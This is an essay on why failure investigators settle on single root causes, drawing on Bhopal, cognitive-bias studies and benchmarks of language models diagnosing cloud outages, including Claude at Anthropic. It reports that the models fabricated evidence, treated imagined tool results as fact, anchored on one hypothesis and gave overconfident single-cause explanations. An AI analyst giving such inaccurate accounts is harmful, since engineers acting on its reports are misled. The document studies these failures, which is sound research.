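# Single-cause explanations when AI systems investigate failures, including failures of AI

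## Why accident researchers distrust the single root cause

Root cause analysis (RCA) is a procedure for finding the underlying cause or causes of a failure, so that people can fix those as well as the symptoms. Factories, hospitals and nuclear plants use versions of it. In software, the term often refers more narrowly to finding the one fault that started an outage. Site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep a service running and respond when it fails, usually do this work. Afterwards, somebody writes an incident report, also called a postmortem, describing the failure, its causes and the planned repairs.

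Resilience engineering is the study of how complex systems, and the people in them, keep working under changing conditions and why they sometimes fail. Its researchers have long argued that serious failures arise from several interacting conditions, and that an investigator who names only one of them misses most of what there was to learn. The dispute matters more now that AI analysts do some of this work. An AI analyst is a system built on a language model that investigates failures or writes about them. It may read logs, propose a cause, draft the report or search old reports for patterns, and some AI analysts examine the records of other AI systems that have misbehaved. If the researchers are right, an AI analyst that quickly and fluently supplies single causes could do harm even when every cause it names is real.

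In an invented example, a shop's website receives a new release at noon and goes down five minutes later. The servers had been short of memory for a month, and somebody had switched off the memory alarm. The release is the trigger, the last event before the failure. It explains the timing but may explain little else. The memory shortage and the disabled alarm are contributing factors, conditions that helped to produce the failure, whether or not either could have caused it alone. A root cause is the answer at which an investigator stops after repeatedly asking "why?" A report that attributes the outage to the release alone and treats the rest as background is a single-cause narrative.

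### Bhopal at three stopping points

On the night of 2 December 1984, a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, began to release methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and toxic chemical that heats up violently on contact with water. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, teaches the disaster in her 2016 lecture notes *System Safety Introduction*, published by MIT OpenCourseWare. She conservatively estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people died and 200,000 were injured. Plant management blamed operator error, and Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Leveson gives students the facts in stages and asks after each one whether their view of the accident has changed.

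In the first instalment, a relatively new worker was washing out clogged pipes connected to the MIC tanks. The worker closed a valve to isolate the tanks, but nobody inserted the slip blind, a safety disc that backs up the valve in case it leaks. The worker knew that the valves leaked and thought inserting the discs was the maintenance department's job. The maintenance sheet did not mention a disc. An investigator who stops here will recommend adding the disc to the maintenance sheet, retraining, or a reprimand.

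One step further back, a second shift operator should have supervised the washing, but the company had eliminated that position to save money. The fix at this step is to restore the position, which is up to whoever sets staffing levels.

The operator was missing because the plant was losing money. Demand for MIC fell sharply after 1981, and the plant was running at less than half its capacity. Union Carbide pressed its Indian subsidiary to reduce losses but didn't specify how. The plant halved its maintenance and operating staff, and many skilled workers left for safer jobs. Five months before the disaster, local managers shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the MIC near 0 °C. Most people said this was to save money, but the managers said the unit was too small and had never worked well. They also raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C because the MIC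 now stayed at nearly 20 °C. Nobody on the night shift could have fixed these problems. The parent company would have had to either maintain the safety budget of a loss-making plant that held tens of tons of MIC or close it.

All three accounts can be true. They differ in who has to make a change and how many other dangers that change would address. Using a slip blind, for example, does not cool a warm tank. The most immediate fix also appears to have been too weak. A 1982 audit had already listed filter cleaning without slip blinds, along with leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, and the plant's manager had reported that every improvement was done.

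After the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide and the US workplace safety regulator announced that such an accident could not happen at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, because the plant had better equipment and staff and America had a "higher level of technical culture". Eight months later, a similar accident there sent about 100 people to hospital for short stays. Leveson attributes the milder outcome to luck, including the wind direction and a less toxic substance in the tank.

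Engineers Ireland calls the pipe washing the most widely accepted theory of how water reached the tank at Bhopal, but adds that nobody will ever know exactly. If the water came by another route, the slip blind is irrelevant. The explanation would still include the idle refrigeration unit and the overfilled tank, which held 40 to 50 tons when the rules allowed 30.

### Joint causes, stopping rules and control

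The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, compressed the general argument into eighteen short points. Hazardous systems acquire layers of defence, so a single fault seldom gets through. A catastrophe needs several small faults together, each of them necessary and only the combination sufficient. In symbols, suppose that a failure F happens exactly when conditions A, B and C all hold:

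F = A ∧ B ∧ C

Under the counterfactual test, a condition is a cause if the failure would not have occurred had that condition been different. A, B and C all meet this test, so it gives no basis for calling A the root and the other two the background. Cook therefore calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" and traces the habit to a social need to blame something specific and local.

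Contributing factors can differ greatly in how much they contributed, so even a long list of them is not enough to explain an accident. At Bhopal, the vent scrubber, a device for neutralising escaping gas, was out of service on the night of the leak, which seems an obvious entry on a list of causes. But Leveson reports that the gas came out at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle, so a working scrubber might have changed little.

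Removing any one condition would have prevented the accident, but Cook argues that the identical accident was already very unlikely to recur, because the mixture of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing. A fix aimed at the last event in the old sequence therefore adds little safety, and it usually adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Leveson seems to disagree, warning that organisations that treat symptoms have the same accident over and over. I think the two views are compatible, because the exact sequence rarely returns but the conditions behind it keep causing similar accidents. Bhopal, for example, had six serious incidents between 1981 and 1984.

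John Allspaw brought Cook's formula into software engineering in *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap. He added that engineers oversimplify partly because failure makes them uncomfortable, so they want the investigation over with, and partly because some outages are too complex for one person to keep in mind. AI has since made systems change faster. Vanessa Huerta Granda, a resilience engineering manager, points out in the abstract for *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (QCon San Francisco, 2026) that models receive updates and agents gain new tools and permissions, so a system may already have changed by the time anyone acts on the lessons of an incident.

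Every cause has causes of its own, so every investigation has to stop somewhere. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Jens Rasmussen argued that identifying causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", because the evidence alone does not determine where to stop. In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, Erik Hollnagel borrows Nietzsche's idea that a familiar explanation brings relief, and suggests that investigators tend to stop at the first one they find.

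In an event-chain model of accidents, one failure leads to the next until the loss occurs, and the investigator traces the chain backwards. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson proposed a different model, intended to go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors, including social and organisational ones. The model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, according to a restatement of it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Managers direct operators, operators and software direct machines, and regulators oversee the whole system. The investigator asks why the controls at each level failed to keep the system in a safe state.

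Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's paper, describes event chains as weakest at explaining accidents that arise between components that all worked as designed. Leveson's lecture notes give the example of the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Pilots could receive instructions from both air traffic control and TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, and nothing coordinated the two. The TCAS pilot's guide was ambiguous about which took precedence. One aircraft's operations manual forbade manoeuvres contrary to TCAS in one section, and in another called the controller's instructions the most important tool. "Pilot error" would be a poor summary of the collision, because the pilots' guidance was contradictory and the same conflict had brought two Japanese airliners within 300 feet of each other a year earlier, injuring about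 100 people.

In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) link the stopping rule to a warning from Hollnagel. Because the choice of end point is partly arbitrary, the causes that investigators emphasise depend heavily on their assumptions about how accidents happen. Hollnagel calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", and it applies to Leveson's model, STAMP, as much as to any other. An investigator trained in STAMP will tend to find inadequate control, just as one trained to look for broken parts will tend to find a broken part. An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, includes STAMP among the ready-made models behind accident analysis and criticises investigators for rarely making such models explicit.

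### Hindsight and simplicity in human judgment

Knowing the outcome also handicaps investigators. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this effect. Students read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the result. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of the groups.

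Students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six such experiments, each with four reported outcomes. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who weren't told any outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average rise was still 9.2 points.

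The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale, a task closer to what an accident investigator does. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had, and 4.28 among those given no outcome. Similarly, a log entry that looks like noise on the afternoon of an outage can look like an unmistakable warning the next morning.

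Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Fischhoff's students also never had to name a cause, so although hindsight bias may explain why a chosen cause looks obvious afterwards, it does not explain why people would choose only one.

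For that, Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, is the better guide. Participants played doctor to an alien with two symptoms. One disease could account for both, or two separate diseases could account for one each. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% preferred the single disease. That is a reasonable bet if all the diseases are about equally rare. So Lombrozo told 144 further students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, the probabilities are:

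- one disease: 50/750 ≈ 0.07
- two diseases: (610/750) × (620/750) ≈ 0.67

Two diseases were therefore ten times as likely as one, but over a third of the students still chose a single disease. Across all eight versions, six of which favoured two diseases, 71% chose one disease. As a group, the students answered as if they had started out believing that one disease was about four times as likely as two. When two diseases were in fact twice as likely, that starting belief would have made one disease seem twice as likely instead, and about two thirds of students chose it.

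The preference also distorted memory. In another experiment, participants saw the aliens' test results case by case. When two diseases were twice as likely an explanation as one, participants who still chose one disease later estimated that 19% of the population had it. Those who chose two diseases estimated 8% for that same disease, and the true figure was about 7%. An engineering team that favours one kind of cause might also remember it as more common than it was, though participants in this study were not investigating real failures.

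Better evidence weakened the preference for a single cause. When Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single-disease explanation, compared with 61% of students who saw the same base rates without that figure. Accident investigators rarely know how often possible causes occur together.

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo later tested whether people judge an explanation's simplicity by its total number of causes or by its number of unexplained causes. In one version of their task, two diseases had jointly produced the symptoms, and a third disease might have caused both of them. The account with all three diseases has more causes but only one unexplained cause, and 83% preferred it. When the extra disease explained only one other disease, and so didn't reduce the number of unexplained causes, 44% chose the longer account. The sample was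 small, with 36 people after exclusions. If the result carries over to incident reports, a report can list a dozen factors and still satisfy readers' preference for a single cause, as long as all the factors trace back to one origin.

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference for a single cause strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's alien example. The preference was only modest when the alternative was two jointly sufficient causes of one effect, which is how Cook describes accidents. Lombrozo's figures therefore probably overstate the preference for a single cause in real investigations.

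### What root cause analysis gets right

Some failures do have a dominant fault, and an analyst who lists it as one of thirty equal causes makes it harder for the reader to find. Even Bhopal supports this. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), uses the disaster to show how one failed pump can defeat several safety layers at once. Layers that depend on the same pump are hardly separate, and one repair may restore them all.

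A deeper explanation can also rest on a single cause. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells Leveson's example from the late nineteenth century, when about 16,000 American railway workers died in seven years while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed worker error. Eventually the law forbade coupling by hand. The managers' mistake was picking the wrong cause, since a single cause, the design of the task, was enough to point to the remedy.

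Time pressure also encourages people to settle on a single cause. During an outage, responders can undo a bad release in minutes, but they can't rebuild a lost training programme, so they are right to focus on the trigger. This becomes a problem when investigators repeat the same answer in the incident report, which should explain why the system was vulnerable.

Competent root cause analysis (RCA) is not limited to one cause. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes a method, used in the Swedish nuclear industry since the 1990s, that gives equal attention to human, organisational and technical factors. In *Looming Liability Machines (LLMs)*, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas (2024) describes good RCA as examining people, process, equipment, materials, environment and management, and the relations between them. Much of the resilience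 engineers' criticism therefore applies to RCA done in a hurry rather than RCA done well. The critics' own analyses also have no natural stopping point. Leveson, for example, could have gone on from the plant's finances to the market for pesticides. It makes sense to stop where somebody has the power to change something, as long as the investigators give that reason in their report.

### The question, the analyst and the organisation

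An AI analyst may return a single cause because of the model or because the question allowed only one. Demirbas was reacting to a paper about a system in which a language model predicted the root cause category of a cloud incident and then wrote a narrative explaining it. A system that must choose one category will name only one, even when the evidence supports several conditions.

The analyst can also narrow an open question to a single cause. People do this through the habits that Fischhoff and Lombrozo measured. A language model might do it by anchoring, which means settling early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives. An investigator can check by giving the same model the same evidence and explicitly inviting it to name several causes. If it names several good ones, the original wording probably caused the narrow answer.

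Finally, the organisation that receives the analysis can discard most of it. Ideally, investigators identify causes and then fix them. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) examine what else shapes their recommendations. Earlier research had pointed to cognitive and political biases. A report that lists eight contributing factors can therefore lead to a single ticket for one team, and a reader who sees only the ticket will blame the analyst for leaving out the rest.

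In an August 2024 post, Demirbas predicted that language models would produce superficial analyses of failures. Demirbas's larger fear was that managers would find those analyses good enough, stop hiring and training engineers to investigate failures, and discover the loss of skill years later. The post cites Leveson on the operator's position that had been cut at Bhopal. Demirbas also expected automation surprise, in which people build on a tool after early successes and cannot work out what went wrong when it fails. On this view, investigating a failure matters more than naming its cause, because engineers come to understand their system by investigating. Demirbas offered no test of these claims, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's. A commenter who worked on such tools replied that they already diagnosed events well in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many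 machines, if engineers prepared the data and prompts carefully.

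## A controlled test of language models diagnosing cloud failures

Researchers can test part of Demirbas's prediction by deliberately introducing a fault into a system and asking a language model what went wrong. Because they know the fault, they can check the answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, reports 48,000 such runs, which took 228 days of computing time.

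The faults were in microservice applications, which split a website into many small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one service often appears as errors in another, which may be several steps away. The first dataset came from an application called MicroSS and had 152 faults of five types, such as high memory use or a missing file, in ten possible places. The second came from a demonstration shop called Online Boutique and had 148 faults of 15 types in 56 possible places, which makes a lucky guess much less likely.

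The team chose six models that anyone can download, because they expected companies to run such tools on their own machines for privacy. The models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion. The others were Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

### From alerts to ranked hypotheses

Cloud systems record metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (text messages) and request traces (records of which service called which). The researchers first reduced these to alerts. A metric triggered an alert when it was more than three standard deviations from its mean. They kept errors and rare messages from the logs, and a program picked out traces with unusual response times or status codes. They also used each system's documentation and configuration files to map which services exchange data and which machines host them.

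The model then worked in one of three ways. In the single-pass workflow, it received the alerts and the whole map and answered in one step. In ReAct, it received the alerts and alternated between reasoning and calling tools, for example to list a component's neighbours or the paths between two components. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan first and adjusted it after each step. DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools, so it ran only in the single-pass workflow.

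Every run ended with three hypotheses, ranked from most to least likely. Each had four parts: a component, a fault type, a path through the map from that component to an alert, and a written justification. The researchers scored the list with top-k accuracy:

A@k = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[V_s ∈ H_s[k]], summed over every fault s in S

Here S is the set of faults, V_s is the correct answer for fault s, and H_s[k] is the model's first k hypotheses. The bracketed term is 1 if the correct answer is among them and 0 otherwise. If a model ranks the correct answer first in 10 of 100 cases, ranks it second in 30, and omits it in the other 60, its A@1 is 0.10 and its A@3 is 0.40.

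The larger Qwen 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, did best. Its top three hypotheses included the right component with the right fault type for 36% of the MicroSS faults and 9% of the Online Boutique faults, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Its first hypothesis was right for 31% and 3.5%. The models therefore extracted some information from the alerts, but an engineer who followed their advice would usually have started with a wrong diagnosis.

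Tools did not reliably help. Llama 3.2 had the right component in its top three for 31% of MicroSS faults in a single pass, 23% with ReAct and 5% with Plan-and-Execute, where most of its runs ended in execution errors. The models were also often more accurate without the request traces. Given the traces, they tended to concentrate on which service had called which and overlook other relationships, such as which machine hosted a service.

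A model could name the right fault without giving a sound explanation. The researchers checked only whether each path existed on the map, which is a much weaker test than checking whether the fault had travelled along it. The smaller Qwen 3 model, using ReAct, had the right component and fault type in its top three for 29% of MicroSS faults, but even by this weak test it had a valid path for only 2%. It had consulted the map in fewer than a quarter of its ReAct runs.

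### Sixteen reasoning failures

To find out how the models went wrong, the team read 30 outputs and drafted a list of reasoning failures. They refined it over seven rounds, comparing a person's labels with a judge model's on 20 more outputs in each round. GPT-5 then applied the final list of 16 failures to 3,073 transcripts, about a sixth of the 19,200 in the main experiment. Two team members reviewed 30 of the labelled transcripts and reported an agreement of 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

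Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the share of transcripts with each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | Rests a claim on real but weak evidence | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link without support from the alerts or map | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
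| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert that does not exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Metric misreading | Reads falling memory use as a leak, for example | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Follows some alerts and skips earlier or more frequent ones | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
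| Temporal misordering | Puts a cause after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Internal contradiction | Makes incompatible statements | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Arithmetic error | Miscalculates | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Anchoring | Settles early on one hypothesis | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
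| Excessive speculation | Rambles instead of checking | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Failure to update | Keeps a claim after contrary evidence | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repetition | Repeats plans without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Simulation | Treats imagined tool results as fact | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

A web summary of the study, the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, lists fabricated evidence as one of the two most common failures. In these figures, however, spurious causal attribution was more common than fabricated evidence in every workflow.

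The low single-pass figures for anchoring and failure to update should be interpreted cautiously. The judge was told to mark anchoring only if a model had an opportunity to explore and offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. A model that answers at once leaves less exploration to inspect. It also receives no later evidence, so it has little opportunity to fail to update.

The researchers then compared how often the models were right with and without each failure. If p₁ is the share of correct answers among transcripts with the failure and p₀ is the share among those without it, the risk difference is p₁ − p₀ and the relative risk is p₁/p₀. For anchoring, failure to update, repetition and arbitrary evidence selection, the risk difference was below −0.15 and the relative risk was below 0.55. For instance, if 40% of the transcripts without anchoring were correct, fewer than 22% of those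 with it would be.

Spurious causal attribution was far more common, but it was not among these clear warning signs. The scoring may explain part of this. The researchers counted a transcript as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as having a reasoning failure if any of them contained one. A transcript with a correct first hypothesis and an invented causal link in the third would therefore count as both. Riddell and colleagues noticed this effect with insufficient evidence and confused provenance, two failures that were associated with more correct answers. They had required three hypotheses, and models with only one or two good ideas added weaker ones to reach three.

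These associations do not establish that anchoring caused the wrong answers, since a confusing case could produce both. Hindsight may also have biased the judge, GPT-5. The researchers described the correct answer to it as context and told it not to mark a failure solely because the model had disagreed with that answer, so GPT-5 seems to have known which runs were wrong. Fischhoff gave his students a similar instruction to disregard the outcome, and it barely reduced their hindsight bias. If GPT-5 has the same weakness, it would have found anchoring more readily in runs it knew had failed.

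The list has no entry for hindsight or for a preference for simple explanations, so the study cannot show whether the six models share the human habits that Fischhoff and Lombrozo measured. A researcher could easily test for the preference with Lombrozo's alien diseases, by giving a model the base rates and counting how often it still chose the single disease.

### One fault, one component

The Waterloo team built the assumption of a single cause into the data, the question and the score. The MicroSS records began with 16,205 injected faults. The team discarded any fault that overlapped the previous one or followed it by less than 45 seconds, which left 12,522 before further filtering. The discarded faults were the closest thing in those records to a failure with several causes, although they were separate injections that happened to coincide and did not necessarily interact. In the prompt,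 the researchers told the model that each root cause lay in one component and asked for "the single exact node". They scored each hypothesis by comparing it with one recorded answer.

They acknowledge that real faults can coincide, but they had good reason to exclude such cases, because a single known fault gives a clean test of reasoning. The drawback is that the test leaves out failures like this invented one. A shop's cart service leaks memory slowly, and a nightly restart normally clears the leak before it causes trouble. One evening, a backup job fills most of the memory on the machine that hosts the cart. The machine runs out of memory and kills the cart service, so customers can't check out. The cart would have fitted into the remaining memory if it hadn't been leaking, and it would have lasted until the restart if the backup job hadn't run.

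Both conditions pass the counterfactual test. In the Waterloo format, however, an analyst has to list them as rival hypotheses, one more likely than the other. Suppose the dataset records the leak as the correct answer:

| Analyst's answer | A@1 | A@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the leak first and never mentions the host | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks the leak first and explains in the justification that both conditions were necessary | 1 | 1 |
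| Ranks the host first and the leak second, with the same full explanation | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who understood the whole failure scores no higher than one who missed half of it, and scores lower if they listed first the half that is counted as wrong. The justification can explain the whole failure, but it does not affect these accuracy scores.

This effect of the question is different from anchoring. An anchored analyst who suspects the leak never asks whether the host might be to blame instead, but even an analyst who considers both has to choose one for the answer. GPT-5 found anchoring in 24% of the ReAct transcripts and in fewer under the other workflows, whereas the one-component rule applied to every run. Without anchoring, the models would probably have chosen better single causes, but the scored answer would still have left out the interaction between causes.

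Researchers could measure the models' own tendency to give single-cause explanations by injecting two conditions that bring the system down only in combination, and letting the model name any number of components.

Root cause analysis does not inherently require naming a single cause. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker et al., 2026) defines the task as finding the subset of a system's components that caused the failure. Under that definition, "cart and host" is a valid answer, although it doesn't explain how the two combined.

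### Frontier models and newer benchmarks

The Waterloo models are weak by the standards of late 2026. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 90 cases from eight public datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked a correct component first in 74% to 87% of cases, depending on the tools they had, compared with 5.5% for random guessing. The scores are not directly comparable with Waterloo's, because the newer models only had to name the component and could search the raw data with some of the tools, but the gap is very large. On the Online Boutique faults, which came from the OpenRCA benchmark, no Waterloo model named the right component first more than 11% of the time. On 14 OpenRCA cases from several systems, two of the cheaper 2026 models averaged 65.5% when they worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

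Bi and colleagues cite one harder test, ITBench-AA, a set of enterprise IT tasks from Artificial Analysis and IBM. According to the title of its 2026 announcement, frontier models scored below 50% at launch. Models have improved quickly since then.

In the newer results, GPT-6.1 Sol examined a smaller share of each system's components than the weaker GPT-6 Luna (12%, against 16% to 21%) but was right 14 to 18 percentage points more often. Giving either model more time to reason led it to examine more components but raised its accuracy by only two to four points. A tool that forces an analyst to look at more components may therefore help little unless the analyst can also tell which evidence matters.

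In one case, the same model reached different conclusions depending on the program around it. A shop's inventory service had lost its connection to the programs that did its work, so it refused every call from the cart service. Inventory went quiet without logging any errors, while the cart's error rate climbed and its log filled with refused connections. GPT-6 Luna correctly blamed inventory when Bi and colleagues let it investigate freely or gave it a broad package of evidence at once. It blamed the cart when it worked inside FoA, a published diagnosis agent with fixed procedures. The procedure FoA matched to the incident had no step for reading logs, and FoA accepted the cart as the root cause after the first round. A reader who saw only FoA's report might have accused the model of anchoring, although FoA's designers had left the decisive evidence out of the procedure.

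Even the correct answer, "inventory", only identifies where the failure is, like naming the tank that leaked at Bhopal. An engineer would know where to look, but not how the service lost its connection or why nobody caught the mistake before customers did.

Some researchers now grade the explanation as well as the location. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 500 cases each and traced how each fault spread from service to service. Even when agents identified the source correctly, they were worse at reconstructing that route than at listing the affected services. The paper cites a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to the benchmark that Waterloo used, where agents found a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. Scoring only the location therefore overstates how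 well these systems understand a failure.

Cases with several causes remain rare. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 20 because they contained multiple faults outside a scenario designed for them. Three of the final 90 have two root causes, and naming either one first counts as a success on the headline measure. Their second measure is stricter. If a case has t true causes and the analyst ranks one of them in position r, that cause earns

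1 / (1 + max(0, r − t))

and the case score is the average over its causes, with zero for any cause the analyst leaves out. With two causes, an analyst who lists both in the first two places scores 1, one who lists the second cause in third place scores 0.75, and one who names only one of them, in either of the first two places, scores 0.5. This rewards a fuller answer, but three cases are too few to have much influence on the average.

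Lu and colleagues also accept either service as correct when a case has two. Their score for the route is more demanding. It compares the links in the agent's account, E, with the links in the true one, E*:

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

Suppose faults in services A and B both spread to service C, which gives two true links. An agent that reports only the link from A to C scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67, and one that reports both links scores 1, so the score penalizes leaving out a cause. But an agent that thinks either fault alone would have brought down C also scores 1, because it reports the same two links as an agent that knows both faults were needed.

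## Claude investigating outages of Claude at Anthropic

Engineers responding to outages rarely face problems as tidy as those in a benchmark. Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic keeping the company's language model, Claude, running for customers, describes these messier problems in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk given at QCon London on 17 March 2026. Since about January 2026, Palcuie has often turned to Claude before opening a monitoring dashboard. But Palcuie says Claude can't fix incidents by itself, and offers as evidence that the reliability team is still hiring.

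Palcuie divides the work using a scheme from the US Air Force: observe, orient, decide, act. Claude is "superhuman" at observing, which here means querying metrics and reading logs. Palcuie does not trust it to orient, that is, to work out what the observations mean.

### Reading logs faster than the experts

On New Year's Eve 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It queried the last hour of errors and found an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images.

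Claude then searched for the senders and found about 200 accounts that all sent 22 images and started at about the same time that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and the same pattern of addresses. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud.

Palcuie admits that an engineer working alone would have filed a bug for the API team and not disturbed the account-abuse team during its holiday. Claude had the help of two files, one by Palcuie explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems and another describing the company's data tables. It found both the faulty image code and the accounts that triggered it, and the errors required both. But an engineer who took Claude's advice literally would have left the bug unfixed, and a legitimate customer sending 22 images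 could have triggered it.

In a second case, server software was crashing, and a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months asked Claude to examine the logs. Claude named the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages. It then found that the crashes affected two hardware platforms and involved duplicate identifiers. Palcuie counts this as gathering signals rather than reasoning about the cause, because somebody still had to explain where the duplicates came from.

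### A lost cache that looked like a surge in demand

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. These do not change as the text grows, so the servers save them in a key-value (KV) cache. The servers process the whole prompt once, a step called prefill, and then add one token at a time.

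For a prompt of n tokens and a reply of m tokens, the number of tokens the servers must process is:

- without a cache: n + (n + 1) + … + (n + m − 1) = mn + m(m − 1)/2
- with a cache: n + m − 1

A 1,000-token prompt with a 100-token reply takes 104,950 token computations without a cache and 1,099 with one. If the servers lose the cache, they have to prefill the prompts again. When that happens to many conversations at once, the servers need computing power that nobody has set aside. Palcuie says that Claude has this kind of incident quite often.

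Palcuie's graph of such an outage shows requests roughly doubling as errors appear. Requests and errors later fall together. Whenever Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem and that Anthropic should add servers.

The answer was plausible because a rush of customers can overload servers and produce the same two lines, and rising demand was causing Anthropic trouble. In *Life comes at you fast*, a post on a software reliability blog, Hochstein recalls that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had linked the company's outages to unexpectedly fast growth.

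Palcuie had seen this outage many times and knew that a lost cache creates extra work. The first line appears as "filter requests" in the transcript of the talk, probably a mishearing of "prefill requests". If so, the line would double when servers reprocessed old prompts, even if customers sent nothing new.

An engineer who believes there is a capacity shortage adds servers, while one who suspects the cache finds out why it was lost and tries to salvage what remains. New servers might have reduced the errors by sharing the prefill work, but they would not have stopped the cache from failing again. The lack of spare capacity did contribute to the outage, since with enough idle machines customers might never have noticed the loss, but Claude was wrong to treat the extra load as the original cause.

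Unlike the Waterloo prompt, Palcuie's question did not limit the answer to one cause. But Claude may have had too little evidence. In the fraud case, it could search logs, code and account records. Here, Palcuie describes asking about a graph and does not say whether Claude could check the state of the cache. Repeating the question with that measurement would help to distinguish poor reasoning from missing data.

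Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in Claude's file of standing instructions addressed this particular confusion, but Palcuie expects Claude to mistake correlation for causation in "the other 99 situations". Palcuie also worries that a new colleague would accept Claude's explanation that capacity was the cause. Experienced engineers make the same mistake when they see two lines on a graph move together and blame the latest release. Palcuie expects later models to improve.

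### Incident reports with the history missing

After an incident, Palcuie gives Claude the Slack channel, the transcript of the video call and a template, and asks for a postmortem. Claude is good at the tedious work of assembling a timeline from hundreds of messages. Palcuie calls the result an "80% story", readable and convincing, but finds Claude "very jumpy" about root causes. It settles on one cause, such as a rollout, and neglects the company processes that let the rollout do damage.

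Palcuie says this happens because Claude does not know the system's history. For example, messages from the night of an outage may show that the backup database failed to take over, but the reason nobody had tested it may exist only in an engineer's memory. A more capable model would not recover that reason from the same messages, so somebody would have to ask the engineer.

Palcuie's team therefore tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and nobody treats the report as official until people have resolved every to-do. Palcuie has seen unvetted reports spread through a company and cause a "loss of truth". Claude can usefully summarise a collection of reports for planning once people have checked them. The to-dos mark only the points where Claude registers doubt, though, and it apparently had none about the capacity shortage. In an interview for QCon London, Palcuie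 said that the model sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

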